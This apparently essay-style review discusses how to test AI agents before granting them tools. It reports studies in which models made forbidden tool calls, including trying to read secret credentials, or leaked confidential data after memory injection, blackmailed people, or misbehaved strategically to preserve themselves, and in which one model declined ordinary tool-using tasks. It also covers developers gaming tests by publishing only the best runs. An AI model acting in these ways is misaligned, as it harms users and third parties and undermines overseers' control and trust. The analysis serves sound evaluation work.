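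Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, counted runs in which a model attempted a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final reply. They tested six commercial and open models with simulated tools in six regulated fields, over 17,420 runs. Even when the system prompt stressed safety, they found 219 such runs. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

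Some of these refusals may have been sincere. A model could have retrieved a record, realised from its contents that it should not have opened it, and then declined to pass it on. That is better than disclosing the record, but the model has still opened a patient's file. If the tool sends money instead of reading data, refusing afterwards does not reverse the payment.

Claude's good score should also be read with care, because it is a poor guide to what Claude does in a task that requires tools. With a neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. This was mainly because it declined to start, using no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

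When Claude did make a forbidden call, its reasoning had usually identified the danger. In one run, its reasoning identified an attempt at manipulation and concluded that it should not help. Claude then tried to read four secret credentials anyway, reasoning that the tools' access controls would stop it if necessary, and they did. A developer that relaxes such controls because the model seems cautious could remove the protection that the model's reasoning relied on.

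Judging a model only by its tool calls can also mislead. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (*Before Retrieval Begins*, 2026) gave seven small open models a web page tool and 296 harmful requests. Mistral-7B used the tool for only 8% of the requests, but it gave harmful answers from its own knowledge to most of the rest. Overall, about a third of the models' tool calls on harmful requests came with a written refusal. Training models to refuse in plain text made some of them use the tool less often for harmful requests, but it did not eliminate unsafe calls.

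Testing in chat still has some use, but it can't by itself justify giving a model access to tools. A test with simulated tools doesn't have to be expensive. Cartagena and Teixeira collected all their data in two days for about $120 in fees.

### When the wording, the task or the model changes

In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs when the system prompt included an instruction to check that each action was authorised, but in only 16% when the instruction was to use all relevant tools before responding. Claude's rate varied less, from 74% to 95%. DeepSeek's rose from 21% to 50% when the prompt encouraged tool use, because for some reason it made fewer calls of every kind.

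Asking a model to think first can also have opposite effects on different models. Yu and colleagues presented potentially harmful actions as necessary for a greater good. DeepSeek's model went ahead in 77% of cases when it acted directly, but in 7% when it first wrote a plan and a reflection on security. Planning raised a Mistral model's rate from 67% to 87%. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 30 requests of each kind, but a developer cannot assume that a planning step makes every model safer.

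A model that passes a test may fail it after a small change to the task. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) studied agents that had saved an attacker's instruction in their memory. When a simulated user later asked them to draft an email, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs each. By the rule of three, this would suggest a leak rate of at most about 7%. But the models had almost never sent an email in those runs, so they had almost no opportunity to leak anything. When the user asked them to send one, they leaked confidential material in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs respectively.

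Leong also found that GPT-5 leaked in 1 of 10 runs and its successor, GPT-5.1, in all 10. A developer therefore cannot assume that a good result for one version of a model will hold for the next, even when the tools are the same.

Later versions of a model can also behave better than earlier ones. According to Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic has reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in its original blackmail tests. A blackmail result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence against a Claude model released in 2026. But a developer can train against scenarios it already knows, and Lynch and colleagues still found other failures when they searched for them.

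A test result therefore applies to a model together with its instructions, tools and task. A developer that changes one of these should repeat the tests where the change gives the model a new way to fail, but doesn't have to repeat them all. Leong's result, for example, is a reason to test again when an agent that writes drafts gets permission to send them.

### Contrived scenarios and prompted behaviour

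Some critics would give the blackmail results no weight. Nostalgebraist, a blogger who writes about language models, called the research "deeply, offensively unserious work", according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic itself said that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that models usually have other options in real work.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the company does not want Claude to blackmail anyone even in an unrealistic situation, and that the test was meant to find out whether such failures exist. This is a good defence of running the test, but it doesn't show that the result should affect what customers can do with the model.

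A stronger reply came from Nostalgebraist's own work. Nostalgebraist rewrote the scenario to resemble a real use of Claude more closely and to remove reasons for the model to worry about its replacement. Nostalgebraist reported that Claude Opus 4 still "very often misbehaves strategically to preserve itself", and called this more alarming than Anthropic's version. The contrived details therefore don't fully explain the behaviour, although the experiment was informal.

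Mowshowitz argued that misbehaviour is more worrying when a test is obviously artificial, because the model could have recognised the test and behaved well. This would hold for a model disposed to look good in tests, but it is less convincing for one that treats the scenario as fiction, where a villain's email harms no real person.

Lynch and colleagues suggest asking whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way there. A developer deciding whether to give a model email access can ignore the affair in the test scenario and ask how often an agent will find compromising information while someone obstructs its task. It can then recreate that situation in a test with the email tool it plans to offer. Until then, the contrived result is a reason to have a person approve messages to unfamiliar recipients, but not an estimate of how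 often the agent would threaten anyone.

Another complaint is that the testers told the model to misbehave, or nearly did. ARC's prompt gave GPT-4 a reason to hide from the TaskRabbit worker. In the blackmail study, one line told the model to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals. A commentator, Wyatt Walls, found evidence that the self-preservation depended on that line, but Lynch answered that the behaviour persisted without it. The basic scenario in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* gave the model no goal, yet the model still resorted to blackmail in about 11% of runs. A smaller model almost never did.

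The best reply is that prompts are part of real use, a point Walls also made, expecting many real prompts to be careless and badly written. A result should count against access if an honest customer might write a similar prompt. Few customers would tell an agent to gain power, but many would tell it to use every tool available, and that instruction was enough to bring GPT-5.2 down to 16%. Obeying an explicit order to do harm is different, because it is better evidence of how an attacker could use the model than of how the model would treat an honest user.

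A developer that writes a product's system prompt can reasonably discount a failure that occurs only under other instructions, provided that users cannot change the prompt. It cannot assume that programmers who use the API will give the model the same instructions.

### Whether penalties discourage honest testing

If a model loses its tools after a bad result, the developer has a reason not to look for one. It could run fewer tests, choose scenarios that models easily recognise, or train the model on the test until it passes. It could also repeat a test and publish only the best result. In the worked example, a harmful model has a 40% chance of passing one test and a 78% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. If the developer reports only that pass, a reader who knows about the selection should lower the estimated probability that the model is harmful from 5% to about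 4%, rather than to the 2.4% that a pass on a single test would justify.

This is the most serious of the three objections, because it would apply even if every scenario were realistic. The problem is also hard to measure, since a test that a company decided not to run leaves no record. Removing all consequences would leave the developer little reason to hide a bad result, but it would not solve the problem, because the developer would also have little reason to act on the result.

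The best way to give developers a reason to test is to make a model's access to tools depend on it. For example, a model could start with only a sandbox and get network access after an adequate test. The developer would still want a clean result, so it should also commit in advance to the scenarios, the number of runs and publishing every run. Outsiders should write some of the scenarios and keep them secret until the test, so that the developer cannot train the model on them.

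The response to an alarm should also be proportionate. If every alarm led to refusing all tools, developers would have a strong incentive to avoid alarms. In the worked example, monitored network access is still worth 4.5 after an alarm, so the developer can report the alarm honestly and still offer the tool. A developer that finds a fault, repairs it and passes a new test run by someone else should be able to regain full access. A developer that conceals a fault should face a heavier penalty than the fault would have brought.

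Companies can also test one another's models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for agentic misalignment and published the results. Its stated aim was to learn the most concerning things the models might try, not how likely they were to do them in practice. A competitor has no reason to protect the model's launch date, but it may want to find faults, and it usually knows less than the developer about how customers will use the model. Its results are most useful when the developer must respond by repeating the same scenarios with the tools and safeguards it intends to release.
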